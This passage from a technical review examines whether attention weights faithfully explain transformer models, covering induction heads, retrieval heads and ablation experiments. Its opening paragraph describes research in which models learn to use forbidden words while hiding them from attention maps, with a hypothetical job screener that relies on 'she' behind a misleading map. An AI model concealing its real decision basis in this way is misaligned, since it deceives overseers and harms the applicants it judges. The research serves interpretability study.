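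In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi and colleagues (2019) trained models, including BERT, to put little attention on certain forbidden words while still using them. The models compute and use these attention weights themselves, so Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to weights altered by hand doesn't apply. People found the attention maps believable as explanations. A model that screens job applications could rely on the word "she" while its attention map highlights only qualifications. It could do this by copying the information to another position before the attention step, or by writing a very long vector from "she" to make up for the small weight.

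### From recurrent networks to transformer heads

The problem of mixed-up positions also applies to transformers, where earlier heads have already moved information between positions. The results on deception apply too, since Pruthi and colleagues included BERT in their experiments.

The small effect of changing the weights carries over less well to transformers. An LSTM moves information between words without attention, so it can classify a review even when the attention weights are uniform. A transformer relies on its attention heads to move this information, so making all of them attend uniformly in a trained language model would probably do much more damage. Changing only one head might have very little effect, because other heads can supply the same information.

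Retrieval also differs from classifying reviews, where many words may indicate the same label. The closest task in Jain and Wallace's experiments was answering questions about news articles, and Wiegreffe and Pinter observe that shuffling the weights changed the predictions considerably on that task. In the question-answering examples they mention, the search for alternative weights had picked another occurrence of the correct word, which still counts as retrieving the right answer.

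The more reassuring results may not carry over to transformers either. Wiegreffe and Pinter used additive attention, in which a small network computes the scores, while transformers use scaled dot products. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang found that additive attention tracked informative vectors better than scaled dot-product attention did.

### More mass on the target, with and without later layers

*Beyond Multiplicity Correction* reports two experiments that increase target attention mass, one with nothing after the attention step and one inside a transformer. Both compare two ways to stop groups of similar distractors from absorbing attention. Count correction divides each item's weight by the size of its group. Averaging replaces the group with one item that has the group's mean score and mean value.

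In the first experiment, a single softmax matches a bank customer's question to sentences that cover 77 kinds of request, and the answer is the kind that receives the most weight. When half of the kinds had eight sentences each as distractors, ordinary attention put 0.234 of its weight on the right kind and chose it 33.1% of the time. Count correction raised these figures to 0.342 and 53.2%, and averaging raised them to 0.440 and 57.6%. More weight on the right kind didn't always mean more correct answers, even though the weights alone determine the answer. Keeping one random sentence per group put more weight on the right kind than count correction did (0.375) but was less accurate (51.6%).

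The second experiment used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, without further training. The model had to fill in a missing word with one of eight colours, based on facts in the prompt. The intervention replaced the attention of all 12 heads in the last of the six layers, at the position of the missing word. The table compares the results under averaging and count correction.

| Prompt | Difference in attention on relevant tokens | Difference in probability of correct colour |
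|---|---|---|
| Distractor fact repeated four times | +0.00032 | −0.00215 |
| Four related distractor facts | +0.00018 | −0.00159 |
| Four related distractor facts, softmax temperature tuned for each method | −0.00139 | −0.0204 |
| Four relevant positions | −0.00083 | +0.00054 |

In three of the four comparisons, the probability of the correct colour moved in the opposite direction to the attention mass. The preprint calls the change in accuracy inconclusive. It also cautions that the model performed barely above chance, with 13.1% correct on prompts without groups, where guessing would give 12.5%.

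These results are too weak to show that target mass doesn't matter. An increase of 0.0003 is tiny, and a model that can't do the task may have no useful information at the target. Averaging also changes the values that the heads combine, so the intervention doesn't isolate the effect of mass.

### Rescaling attention in long texts

Long texts offer a better test, because models that can do a task on a short text often fail on a longer one. *DySCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a route-finding task. The prompt lists one-way connections between cities, and the model has to follow four of them in the right order. Each city has only one outgoing connection, so the model only has to find the next line at each step.

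As the list grew from about 250 connections to 2,000, the per-step accuracy of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, fell from nearly perfect to about 20%. Ye and colleagues examined retrieval heads, selected because they attend to relevant passages. At most steps, the right connection still ranked in the top 5% by attention from these heads. But its share of their attention fell sharply, as happens when a softmax divides its weight among many more keys.

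Their method, DySCO, uses the ranking to restore some of the lost mass. Before the model generates each token, DySCO averages the attention of the retrieval heads and selects the top-ranked tokens that together hold 95% or 97.5% of it, up to a cap of several thousand. It then adds ln β to the scores of the selected tokens in every head of the model, with β usually 2 or 2.5. If those tokens had a share m of a head's attention, and the scores are otherwise the same, their new share is

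βm / (βm + 1 − m)

With β = 2.5, a share of 0.20 becomes 0.38. A single target token with a weight of 0.010 among them rises to 0.019.

The answers improved in most tests. On the route-finding task with 16,000 tokens, DySCO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 19 to 33 and Qwen3-32B's from 32 to 46. Sharpening all attention equally, without selecting any tokens, raised them to 25 and 40. At 32,000 tokens, DySCO raised Qwen3-32B's score from 21 to 33, while sharpening lowered it to 19. Either method raised Qwen3-8B's score only from 1 to 2.

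Two further controls on Qwen3-8B tested whether the choice of tokens matters. One selected tokens with randomly chosen heads instead of retrieval heads. The other selected tokens once, at the start, and kept boosting the same ones.

| Method | Route-finding, 16,000 tokens | LongBench v2, 64,000 tokens | InfBench multiple choice, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 19 | 43.4 | 61 |
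| DySCO | 33 | 51.2 | 66 |
| DySCO with random heads | 20 | 47.0 | 63 |
| DySCO with fixed tokens | 23 | 47.5 | 64 |

For route-finding, nearly all the gain depended on boosting the right tokens at the right step. On LongBench v2, a set of reasoning questions about long documents, randomly chosen heads produced almost half the gain. Ye and colleagues suggest that these heads also carry a weak retrieval signal.

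With 128,000 tokens, DySCO improved Qwen3-8B by 3.5 points on MRCR, where the model has to find one conversation among many similar ones, and by 6.7 points on LongBench v2. These are relative gains of 22% and 18%, although the paper's abstract gives up to 25%. Ye and colleagues tuned DySCO on MRCR, so the LongBench v2 result is more independent. But they used only 264 LongBench v2 questions across all lengths, so 6.7 points is at most about 18 questions.

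Strengthening the boost by raising β from 2.5 to 3.5 lowered the MRCR score from 19.6 to 18.1 and the LongBench v2 score from 34.7 to 31.7, though both stayed above ordinary decoding. The LongBench v2 drop may be noise, since changing the cap on selected tokens moved that score between 32.7 and 36.8 with no clear pattern.

DySCO also slightly lowered LongBench v2 scores when the model answered without first writing out its reasoning. Ye and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't use the improved attention without that reasoning. DySCO's gains are evidence that attention to the selected tokens matters, but DySCO changes every head at once, so identifying which heads use that attention requires removing particular heads.

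### When more target mass improves the answer

Whether extra weight on the target helps depends on what the other tokens contribute. Suppose that, at full attention, the target would add u to the logit of the right answer, and the other tokens would add r on average, weighted by their current attention. With a target mass of m, the head adds mu + (1 − m)r. If the target gains Δm and the other weights all shrink in proportion, the logit changes by

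Δm × (u − r)

In a film review where most words point to the right label, u might be 5 and r might be 4. Moving 0.2 of the attention to the target adds only 0.2 to the logit, which is probably why shuffling the weights so often made little difference in 2019. In a list of connections where only one line names the next city, r is close to 0, so the same shift adds about 1. The diabetes notes were similar, since only a few words carried the evidence. For a head that suppresses the token it attends to, u is negative, and more attention on the target makes the right answer less likely.

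*Beyond Multiplicity Correction* proves a related guarantee for a single attention step. If no value vector is longer than R and the target mass is m, the head's average differs from the target's value by at most 2R(1 − m). With R = 1 and m = 0.95, the error is at most 0.1. With m = 0.3, the limit is 1.4, which is longer than any value vector and too loose to be useful. A high target mass is therefore enough for a head to approximately recover the target's value, though a head can also do so with less. The answer can improve only if that value contains the information needed to answer the question and the later layers can use it.

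## Tests on synthetic tasks with known solutions

In a synthetic task, the experimenter knows which items the model has to retrieve or combine, so they can check whether the attention weights correctly indicate those items.

### Induction heads

Phrases often recur within a text, so a model can predict the next token by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and predicting whatever followed it. Given "blue cat seven roof blue", this rule predicts "cat". Researchers call an attention head that follows this rule an induction head.

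In small models, the rule takes two heads in different layers. The first attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity, so the vector at "cat" also records that the preceding token was "blue". At the second "blue", the induction head's query matches this record, so the head attends to "cat" and raises the logit for "cat".

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues looked for induction heads in 34 language models with up to 13 billion parameters (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). They scored each head on sequences of 25 random tokens, repeated four times. In ordinary text, a head might attend to a word because it would fit well in the next position, but in a repeated random sequence only the earlier copy indicates which token comes next.

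The prefix-matching score measures where the head reads. It is the average weight that a token gives to whatever followed its earlier occurrence. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a formula for N random tokens followed by one exact copy:

prefix matching = (1/(N − 1)) Σ_i a_{i, i−N+1}, with i running from N + 1 to 2N − 1

In the example, N is 4 and the second "blue" is token 5, so its target is token 5 − 4 + 1 = 2, which is "cat". This score is the same measure as target attention mass. It is also a diagonal measure, with the diagonal shifted N − 1 places. With N = 1,000, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.0007, so a score of 0.3 is far above chance.

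The copying score measures the head's output. Olsson and colleagues multiply this output by the unembedding matrix to get its direct effect on each logit, subtract the mean and keep only the increases. They then calculate the attended token's share of the total increase and rescale it to run from −1 (only other tokens gain) to 1 (only the attended token gains).

They required a high score on both, because many heads copy whatever they attend to without following the induction rule, and a head can find the right token without copying it. Three heads from their largest model show how far the scores can diverge:

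| What the head does | Prefix matching | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats text literally | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Matches words across English, French and German | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Matches abstract patterns | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The literal copier has the lowest prefix-matching score and the highest copying score of the three. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process the translation head's output, and a measure of direct effects would miss that processing. In models with more than 16 layers, they also found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores. These heads attend where an induction head would, but mostly raise the logits of tokens other than the ones they attend to.

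Such heads are exceptions, since a high prefix-matching score usually comes with a positive copying score. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) argues that prefix matching alone is enough to identify induction heads. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of the 1,024 heads scored 0.3 or more, so getting a shortlist from the score takes little compute. But the score loses information. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces which training examples promote induction heads, and its probe worked less well when it measured only prefix matching instead of the whole head.

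### Removing induction heads and replacing their attention

A head can pass both tests and still have no effect on the model's predictions, for instance if other heads do the same thing. Olsson and colleagues therefore removed heads one at a time. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small models without feed-forward layers, almost all of this improvement came from induction heads. They did not run these ablations on the full-scale models, which would have required much more compute.

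Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture so that each head could mix the preceding token's key into the current one, in a proportion the model learned. An ordinary one-layer model can't form induction heads, because the key at "cat" contains nothing about the preceding token, "blue", until a head in an earlier layer copies it there. With the change, one-layer models showed the in-context learning they otherwise lack. This is good evidence that matching on the preceding token is enough to produce the improvement, at least in small models.

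Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described a more direct test of the attention pattern in a comment published with the paper. In two-layer models, Redwood's researchers replaced a head's attention with an idealised pattern and compared the resulting increase in loss, the model's prediction error, with the increase from removing the head. For the head that attends to the preceding token, the idealised pattern avoided 99% of the increase caused by removal. For the induction head, attending only to the first token and to exact matches avoided about 65%, and adding matches on two preceding tokens avoided another 10%. Even in these very small models, this description of the induction head's attention left about a quarter of its benefit unexplained.

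A second mechanism can also produce the same attention pattern, and Olsson and colleagues report evidence of it in GPT-2. An earlier head attends from the second "blue" to the first and copies its position, which is 1. The induction head then adds one to that position and attends to position 2. Either mechanism could give perfect prefix-matching and copying scores, so a researcher can't determine from the scores which one a model uses.

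### Three models, three circuits

Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, extended the induction task to a chain of lookups. Given "a = 3, b = a, c = b", a model has to go from c to b, from b to a and from a to 3. Muşat's small models received random vectors instead of letters and numbers, with four chains mixed together. They had to output every item along each chain, because models trained only on the last item never learned the task.

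Three transformers with 12 layers and one head per layer learned chains of three lookups. Their mean squared error was below 0.01, compared with about 1 for a model that always outputs zero. Muşat studied their attention maps and found that most heads did nothing useful. Each model used four heads, although three would have been enough. In all three models, the first useful head linked the two members of each pair, as in an induction circuit, but the rest of the circuit differed greatly between models.

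An efficient solution to a task is therefore a poor guide to what a particular model has learned. A researcher who had worked out one of these circuits would have been wrong to expect it in the other two models, although all three had the same architecture and task. The bracket models that Wen and colleagues trained varied in a similar way, but their attention was often hard to interpret, whereas Muşat's attention maps had clear patterns.

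To check the interpretation, Muşat overwrote all the attention maps at once. The new maps made idle heads attend uniformly or to their own position, and gave each useful head a weight of 1 on the position it seemed to read and 0 elsewhere. The error stayed below 0.05, so the simplified maps preserved most of each model's accuracy. Removing almost any of the useful paths then raised the error to between 0.17 and 0.89.

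This is a success for attention maps, although Muşat didn't rely on them alone. The maps often suggested several possible mechanisms for a head. Muşat tested these with interventions and chose the simplest one that kept the error below 0.05.

The first useful head in each model was an exception. Making its attention uniform raised the error only to between 0.05 and 0.1, even though the later lookups depend on the links it creates. This is probably because Muşat had already fixed the later heads' attention by hand, so they no longer relied on the first head to find their targets.

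Olsson and colleagues' main ablations have the same weakness, because they keep later attention weights fixed at their values from the intact model. A head that attends to the preceding token could seem unnecessary in such a test, even though the induction head needs it to find the right position.

Muşat trained a fourth model, with 24 layers, on chains of four lookups and later measured how the average attention along each path of its circuit had changed during training. The induction circuit emerged first, after about 450 passes through the data, and the error on the first item fell. The heads for the later items then emerged in order. The measure tracked the model's progress well, but Muşat had chosen the paths by reverse-engineering the finished model, so the measure wouldn't have been available before training ended.

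### Equal entropy and unequal effects in TabPFN

In both tasks, a useful head has a sharp peak on one item. If sharpness itself indicated importance, researchers could find the important heads without knowing their targets. Gupta and colleagues' experiments on TabPFN-2.5, the transformer that makes predictions from tables, test this idea well.

The model has 18 layers, numbered from 0, with three heads per layer that move information between blocks of features. Gupta and colleagues used two synthetic datasets. In the first, the answer is a × b + c, so the model has to multiply two particular features and add a third. In the second, the answer is the square of the sum of 50 features, so it depends on all of them.

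The two equally sharp heads mentioned earlier were Heads 0 and 2 at layer 0 on the first dataset, and only Head 2 mattered. Both had a normalised entropy of 0.22, which means their attention was about as concentrated as an even split over 1.4 of the 4 blocks. On the second dataset, Head 0 had an entropy of 0.22 and Head 2 had 0.24, and again only Head 2 had a large effect, of 0.066 standard deviations.

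The table shows the most extreme value for each head, with its layer in brackets. Effects are in standard deviations of the prediction.

| | Head 0 | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a × b + c** | | | |
| Lowest normalised entropy | 0.22 (0) | 0.61 (0) | 0.21 (6) |
| Largest ablation effect | 0.015 (13) | 0.016 (12) | 0.076 (0) |
| Largest patching effect | 0.228 (13) | 0.196 (12) | 0.228 (6) |
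| **Squared sum of 50 features** | | | |
| Lowest normalised entropy | 0.22 (0) | 0.63 (6) | 0.21 (6) |
| Largest ablation effect | 0.023 (15) | 0.035 (17) | 0.074 (16) |

Entropy does give some information about where Head 2 matters. In their patching experiments, Gupta and colleagues corrupted some of the input features and then restored one head's output from a clean run. On the first dataset, restoring Head 2 had the largest effect at layer 6, where its entropy was lowest. On the second, the largest effect was at layer 13, where its entropy was also fairly low (0.31). They treat this agreement as one of several signals that the head is active in those layers.

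However, the agreement is loose. At layer 13, the clean output moved the prediction away from the correct value instead of restoring it. The agreement also doesn't extend to the other heads. Head 0 was sharpest at layer 0, but patching it had the largest effect at layer 13, where the effect was as large as Head 2's. Head 1 was never very selective, but patching it had nearly as large an effect.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that selective attention is "necessary but not sufficient" for the model to need a head. Head 0 is evidence that it isn't sufficient, but the results don't show that it is necessary. On the squared-sum task, Head 1's entropy never fell below 0.63, yet removing it had almost half as large an effect as removing Head 2. Spreading attention widely may well be useful when a task depends on 50 features.

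Knowing the formula can also help identify misleading ablations. For a × b + c, Gupta and colleagues removed what attention wrote to each block of features. Removing it from the block for c changed the prediction by at most 1%, although the answer depends on c. They link this to c's purely additive role. Another likely reason is that the value of c stays in the residual stream and can reach the output by another route.

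Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that two synthetic datasets can't establish what these heads do in general. Head 2 mattered most at layer 0 on the first dataset and at layer 16 on the second. They suggest that the second task's complexity might explain the difference, but testing this would require many more tasks. They also don't identify which blocks Head 2 attends to at its sharpest layers, so the study doesn't explain why Head 2 matters more than an equally sharp head.

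### A correct lookup that the attention maps don't show

*Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow*, an informal post on a personal website, tests a small model that reads a list of memory cells, each containing one bit, and has to output the bit at a given address. Flipping the bit at that address changed the output to match about 99.5% of the time, while flipping any other bit changed the output about 0.5% of the time. The model was therefore looking up the right cell almost every time.

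With a small memory, the attention maps showed one layer gathering the address and the next attending sharply to the addressed cell. With a larger memory, the final query's attention barely concentrated on the correct cell for most addresses. Activation patching, which restored the clean residual stream at one layer and position at a time, still showed the bit moving from its cell towards the output position over several layers.

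The author first guessed that one layer refines a lookup begun in earlier layers, and then that each head handles a different share of the addresses, but further experiments refuted both guesses. The post illustrates what can happen, and is much weaker evidence than a paper with several training runs and full details. Its result is still consistent with the mathematics of attention.

### From small models to large ones

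One counterexample in a small model is enough to refute a general rule, such as "a head with sharp attention must be important", but it doesn't show how often the rule fails in large models. Muşat found that large language models could answer chains of up to five equations almost perfectly without extra training, so the chain task involves an ability they have. Their accuracy doesn't show that they use any of the circuits from the 12-layer models.

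Larger models also seem to have more backup for their induction heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed the five heads with the most induction-like attention from each of several models, and the models' ability to predict a repeated random block fell by between 3.6% and 63.7%. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that removing only the top induction head from Llama-3.1-8B had little effect when prompts contained a repeated pattern. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* found a similar difference between two small models when it altered their training. The heads' induction scores mostly shifted in the same direction in the model with 14 million parameters, while in the model with 160 million, some heads weakened considerably and others became stronger.

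Olsson and colleagues were fairly open about this problem. They hypothesized that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models too, but their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. During training, heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared abruptly at the same time as in-context learning improved.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested part of that connection in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters and ignored its errors on every token that an induction head could have predicted, which was 31.7% of the training text. After 5,000 steps, the model continued a repeated random sequence correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. Ignoring errors on the same number of randomly chosen tokens left the figure at 93.5%, so training on fewer tokens didn't cause the drop.

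Şahin and colleagues then gave both models 34 tasks that copying can't generally solve, such as naming a country's capital after seeing five examples with other countries. At the end of training, the model with weakened induction heads averaged 19.5%, and the ordinary model averaged 20.6%. When they excluded cases where the answer happened to appear among the examples, the model with weakened induction heads scored 22.1%, and the ordinary model scored 15.1%.

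The main comparison used only one training run per model, and the altered model still had some induction heads. Even so, the comparison is good evidence that these abilities can develop without the sudden rise in prefix matching that Olsson and colleagues observed. Induction heads copy repeated sequences, as the synthetic tests indicated. They also appeared at the same time as other abilities, but that was weak evidence that those abilities depended on them.

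## Retrieval heads in language models, tested by removing them

The strongest evidence for attention measures in large language models comes from research on retrieval heads. Researchers select these heads by where they attend while the model answers a question about a long text, then remove them and check whether the model can still find the answer. In the best of these experiments, the model can't find the answer without the selected heads but still can when the same number of random heads are removed instead.

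### A score for copying

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "retrieval head" and a way to find such heads. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model has to answer a question using a sentence, the needle, placed in unrelated text. One needle recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day as the best thing to do in San Francisco. The researchers checked that the model couldn't answer the question from memory.

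The model generates its answer one token at a time. At each step, a head gets credit for copying if it meets two conditions:

1. Its largest attention weight falls on a position inside the needle.
2. The token at that position is the one the model generates.

The retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that the head copies in this way:

retrieval score = |g_h| / |k|

Here g_h is the set of tokens that head h copies and k is the needle. If the needle has ten tokens and the head's attention peaks on nine of them, each as the model generates that same token, the head scores 0.9. A peak on "Park" while the model generates "sunny" doesn't count, even though "Park" is in the needle.

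This is a strict form of top-1 correct retrieval, because the target is one exact token and the model has to output that token. But it still doesn't measure the size of the attention peak or what the head writes. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, which lowers the logit of the name it attends to, would count as copying whenever the model output that name anyway.

Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle placed at ten depths. They called a head a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1. That threshold is lenient, since a head can pass it by copying, on average, slightly more than one needle token in ten.

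Even so, few heads passed. In models from four families, 45% to 73% of heads scored exactly 0. Only about 3% to 6% scored above 0.1 (less than 5%, according to the abstract), and at most 0.8% scored above 0.5. In a version of Llama 2 7B adapted to handle 80,000 tokens, 12 of the best heads copied at least one token of the needle in every context tested.

Retrieval heads also survived further training. The scores of a base model's heads correlated at 0.84 to 0.91 with those of the same heads after training on longer texts, training for chat or conversion to a mixture of experts. Correlations between different model families were close to 0, which Wu and colleagues attribute to differences in pretraining. But a correlation near 0 should be expected anyway, because heads are numbered arbitrarily and head 5 of layer 10 in one family has no particular counterpart in another.

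### Masking the top heads

When Wu and colleagues masked the 20 highest-scoring retrieval heads in the long-context Llama model, it scored 63.6 on the needle-in-a-haystack test, compared with 94.7 when they masked 20 random heads. Masking more than 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, lowered the score to below 50.

In the examples that Wu and colleagues show, the heads' attention was also informative about individual errors. Sometimes the model recalled Dolores Park but left out the sandwich, and the top heads had not attended to that part of the needle. In other cases the model made up an answer, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge, while the same heads attended mostly to the first tokens of the text, which usually act as an attention sink.

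They repeated the masking on other tasks with Mistral-7B-Instruct. On questions about recent news articles, the F1 score fell to 47.5 when they masked 50 retrieval heads and to 32.3 when they masked 100. It stayed between 55 and 57 when they masked random heads or none.

The results on reasoning are harder to interpret because masking random heads also did a lot of damage. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model answered 45.1% correctly when it wrote out its reasoning. Masking 100 random heads, a tenth of the model's total, reduced this to 21.3%, while masking 100 retrieval heads reduced it to 2.0%. Retrieval heads clearly mattered more, perhaps because each step of the reasoning refers back to earlier text.

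Wu and colleagues also concluded that the heads matter little when the model answers directly from what it knows. The GSM8K results can't support this, because the model got only 2.5% of direct answers right before any masking. The multiple-choice exam questions in MMLU are better evidence. Direct answers there were between 54.0% and 57.2% correct in every condition.

### Attention mass from the question to the evidence

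The copying score needs an answer that appears in the text as tokens. If the evidence is a chart or a photograph, the model has no token to copy. Query-focused retrieval heads, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues proposed in 2025, avoid this problem by using target attention mass instead. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, adapted their score to models that read text and images together:

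S_h = (1/|q|) Σ_{i ∈ q} Σ_{j ∈ T} a_ij

The score is the head's attention from each token i of the question q to the evidence tokens T, summed over T and averaged over q. Computing it doesn't require the model to generate any text.

Some evidence attracts attention whatever the question is. To correct for this, Li and colleagues replaced the question with "N/A", recalculated the score and subtracted it from the original. A head that puts 0.30 of its attention on the evidence with the real question and 0.25 with "N/A" would score 0.05. They then selected the top 5% of heads, which is 58 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B.

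In one test, the model has to match an image hidden inside a larger one to the right candidate. Qwen3-VL-8B got 55.00% right with no heads masked, 35.70% with 58 random heads masked, and 0.00% with the 58 selected heads masked.

Li and colleagues added a second control that many masking studies lack. They removed 58 random heads from the same layers as the selected ones, and accuracy fell to 22.84%. Removing any 58 heads therefore accounts for 19 points of the drop, and removing them from those particular layers accounts for another 13. Only the remaining drop, from 22.84% to 0%, supports the selection method.

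That drop may overstate how much retrieval ability was lost. The model picks from a set of candidates, so a model that had only lost access to the image should still guess right sometimes. A score of exactly 0% suggests it often failed to pick a candidate at all. On other benchmarks, the masked model sometimes answered that the question lacked information or that none of the options fitted.

Masking a whole head also removes everything else it does, so Li and colleagues tried blocking only the heads' attention from the question and the answer to the evidence. Accuracy on text retrieval fell from 100% to 20.62%, and on image retrieval it again fell from 55% to 0%. This comes closer to showing that the heads carry information from the evidence, but Li and colleagues don't report the same test on random heads.

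Accuracy also falls as more heads are masked. On questions about long documents, it was 23.31% with the top 1% of image-retrieval heads masked, 9.99% with 5% masked and 3.33% with 10% masked. But with 10% masked, 28.41% of the outputs were the same words or characters repeated over and over, compared with 1.04% when only 1% were masked. Some of the extra drop in accuracy at 10% therefore probably came from damage to the model's ability to write.

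The selected heads varied with the task. The top 5% of heads for text and the top 5% for images overlapped by 51% on average. When Li and colleagues rendered the text needle as a picture, the overlap with ordinary text retrieval was 79%, so the content seemed to matter more than the format. The heads also varied with length, and only 60% of the image-retrieval heads found at 8,000 tokens were still in the top 5% at 128,000. Yet masking the heads found at 8,000 tokens reduced image retrieval to 0% on texts of over 100,000 tokens.

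Attention from these heads was also useful without masking. Li and colleagues ranked the pages of long documents by how much attention they got from a question. Ranking with the selected heads put a page with the evidence first 64.7% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the best earlier retrieval system in their comparison. Averaging over all the model's heads reached 61.8%, so most of the improvement over the earlier system didn't depend on selecting heads.

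### Replication with random passphrases

*Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) repeated the masking test with a needle that no model could have memorised, a passphrase of five random characters hidden in text from old books. Its score was simpler than the original, measuring how often a head's attention peaked anywhere in the needle as the model answered, whether or not the token there matched the output. The threshold was again 0.1.

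The table compares these results with those of Li and colleagues. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and task | Selected by | No masking | Random heads masked | Selected heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, passphrase, 87 heads | Bayram | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, passphrase, 58 heads | Bayram | 100 | 100 | 58 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, hidden image, 58 heads | Li and colleagues | 55.0 | 35.7 | 0 |
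| Qwen3-VL-8B, questions on long documents | Li and colleagues | 48.2 | 32.2 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, questions on slides | Li and colleagues | 71.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |

The ablation result is very clear for OLMo-2 but only partial for Qwen2.5. Either the score missed some of the Qwen2.5 heads that can retrieve the passphrase, or the model compensated for the removed heads.

The number of retrieval heads in a model depends on how the researcher counts them. Bayram found 42 in LLaMA-2-7B, 47 in LLaMA-3.1-8B, 59 in Qwen2.5-7B and 87 in OLMo-2-7B, or between 4% and 9% of each model's heads. The count for OLMo-2 ranged from 81 to 95 across runs with different text lengths. Late in the main stage of pretraining, it was between 300 and 449, several times higher than in the finished model.

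Two scores can also select different heads. Bayram compared the simpler score with a stricter one that measures attention from the answer tokens back to the needle. Of the heads that either score selected, both selected only 47% in OLMo-2 and 22% in Qwen2.5.

That difference affects the results of interventions. The models in the study encode position with RoPE, which rotates pairs of entries in the queries and keys by angles that depend on the token's position. The pairs rotate at different speeds, and the slower ones are better at distinguishing distant positions. Bayram zeroed the slowest entries in the selected heads and, for comparison, the fastest.

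In Mistral-7B, when Bayram patched half of the heads selected by the first score, recall was only 0.205 lower with the slow entries zeroed than with the fast ones. Doing the same to heads that weren't selected reduced recall to 0.585, so the selected heads didn't seem special. When heads were selected by attention from the answer tokens instead, patching them made recall collapse completely, while patching the control heads had no effect. This was a single run, but it suggests the first score had largely picked the wrong heads in Mistral. Both scores use only attention weights, but they measure attention from different tokens.

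Intervening on too few heads can also hide an effect. In Qwen2.5-14B, zeroing the slow entries in 30% of the detected heads lowered recall by only 0.045 more than zeroing the fast ones. The difference was 0.585 with half of the heads and 0.975 with all of them. Someone who had stopped at 30% could easily have concluded that the slow entries don't matter.

### Keeping only the heads with the lowest entropy

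Selecting heads by entropy would be simpler, because the researcher wouldn't need to know where the evidence is. Michalak and Abreu (2025) tried this in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, using hybrid models, which combine attention layers with recurrent layers that compress the text into a running state. They kept the heads with the lowest attention entropy, the suspected retrieval heads, and removed the rest.

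All three models scored 0% on the needle-in-a-haystack test with every attention head removed, and repeating the text and the question didn't help. This is good evidence that the recurrent layers couldn't retrieve the needle on their own.

The evidence for low entropy as a selection rule is much weaker. Michalak and Abreu report that Jamba-Mini-1.6 retrieved the needle nearly perfectly with about 15% of its heads, or 5 out of 32. But in their detailed results, accuracy is perfect only down to 27 heads, declines gradually down to 6, and then drops sharply, which is inconsistent with that claim.

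Michalak and Abreu also ran no control that kept 5 random heads or the 5 with the highest entropy, so their results can't show that choosing heads by low entropy works better than choosing at random. One reason to doubt this is that a head that attends only to a sink also has low entropy. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, Jamba scored slightly worse with only the low-entropy heads than with no attention heads at all. Michalak and Abreu call their method suboptimal in some cases and recommend studying the heads' weights instead.

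Another of their experiments is more informative about attention. In RecurrentGemma-2B, they changed the attention weights while the model generated its answer:

| Attention during the answer | Retrieval score |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50.3% |
| Needle tokens set to zero | 3.7% |
| All other tokens set to zero | 85.7% |
| All other tokens set to zero, needle tokens given equal weights | 3.7% |

Removing attention to everything except the needle improved retrieval considerably, presumably because it removed distractors. Spreading the remaining attention evenly over the needle's tokens then lowered the score from 85.7% to 3.7%. Each token got the average of the needle tokens' original weights, so the total attention on the needle should have been the same in both cases. The score fell because the attention was no longer concentrated on the right token.

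In the unmodified model, Michalak and Abreu noticed a large peak on exactly the token that the model had to output next, which is the pattern Wu and colleagues' score is designed to detect. The comparison gives some support for requiring an exact match when the model has to repeat a passage, and some reason not to rely on attention mass over a whole sentence. But the intervention was crude because it flattened the weights in every head at once, and Michalak and Abreu say they didn't investigate it thoroughly.

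### Scoring what a head writes towards the answer

All of these methods select heads by attention alone. Gema and colleagues propose logit-contribution scoring (LOCOS), which also accounts for each head's output.

Let y be the correct answer token and u_y its direction in the unembedding matrix. LOCOS estimates how much position j raises the logit of y with a dot product:

φ_j = u_y · (a_j W_O v_j) = a_j (u_y · W_O v_j)

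The first factor is the attention weight, and the second is how much the head would raise the answer's logit if it put all its attention on position j. Gema and colleagues illustrate this with two heads that both attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the answer is "Yuki". One has an attention weight of 0.30 there, but its write points in a direction unrelated to "Yuki", so φ is about 0. The other has a weight of only 0.08 but adds 1.3 to the logit of "Yuki", so it would add about 16 at full attention. An attention score would rank the first head higher, although only the second helps with the answer. The example shows that attention can mislead in this way, but its numbers are invented, so it isn't evidence that this happens often.

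A head could raise the logit of "Yuki" from almost any token, for instance because it promotes names in general. To find heads that draw on the needle in particular, LOCOS compares the needle with the rest of the text. If the needle has L tokens and the model can see N tokens in total, the score for one step is

Σ_{j in needle} φ_j − (L / (N − L)) Σ_{j elsewhere} φ_j

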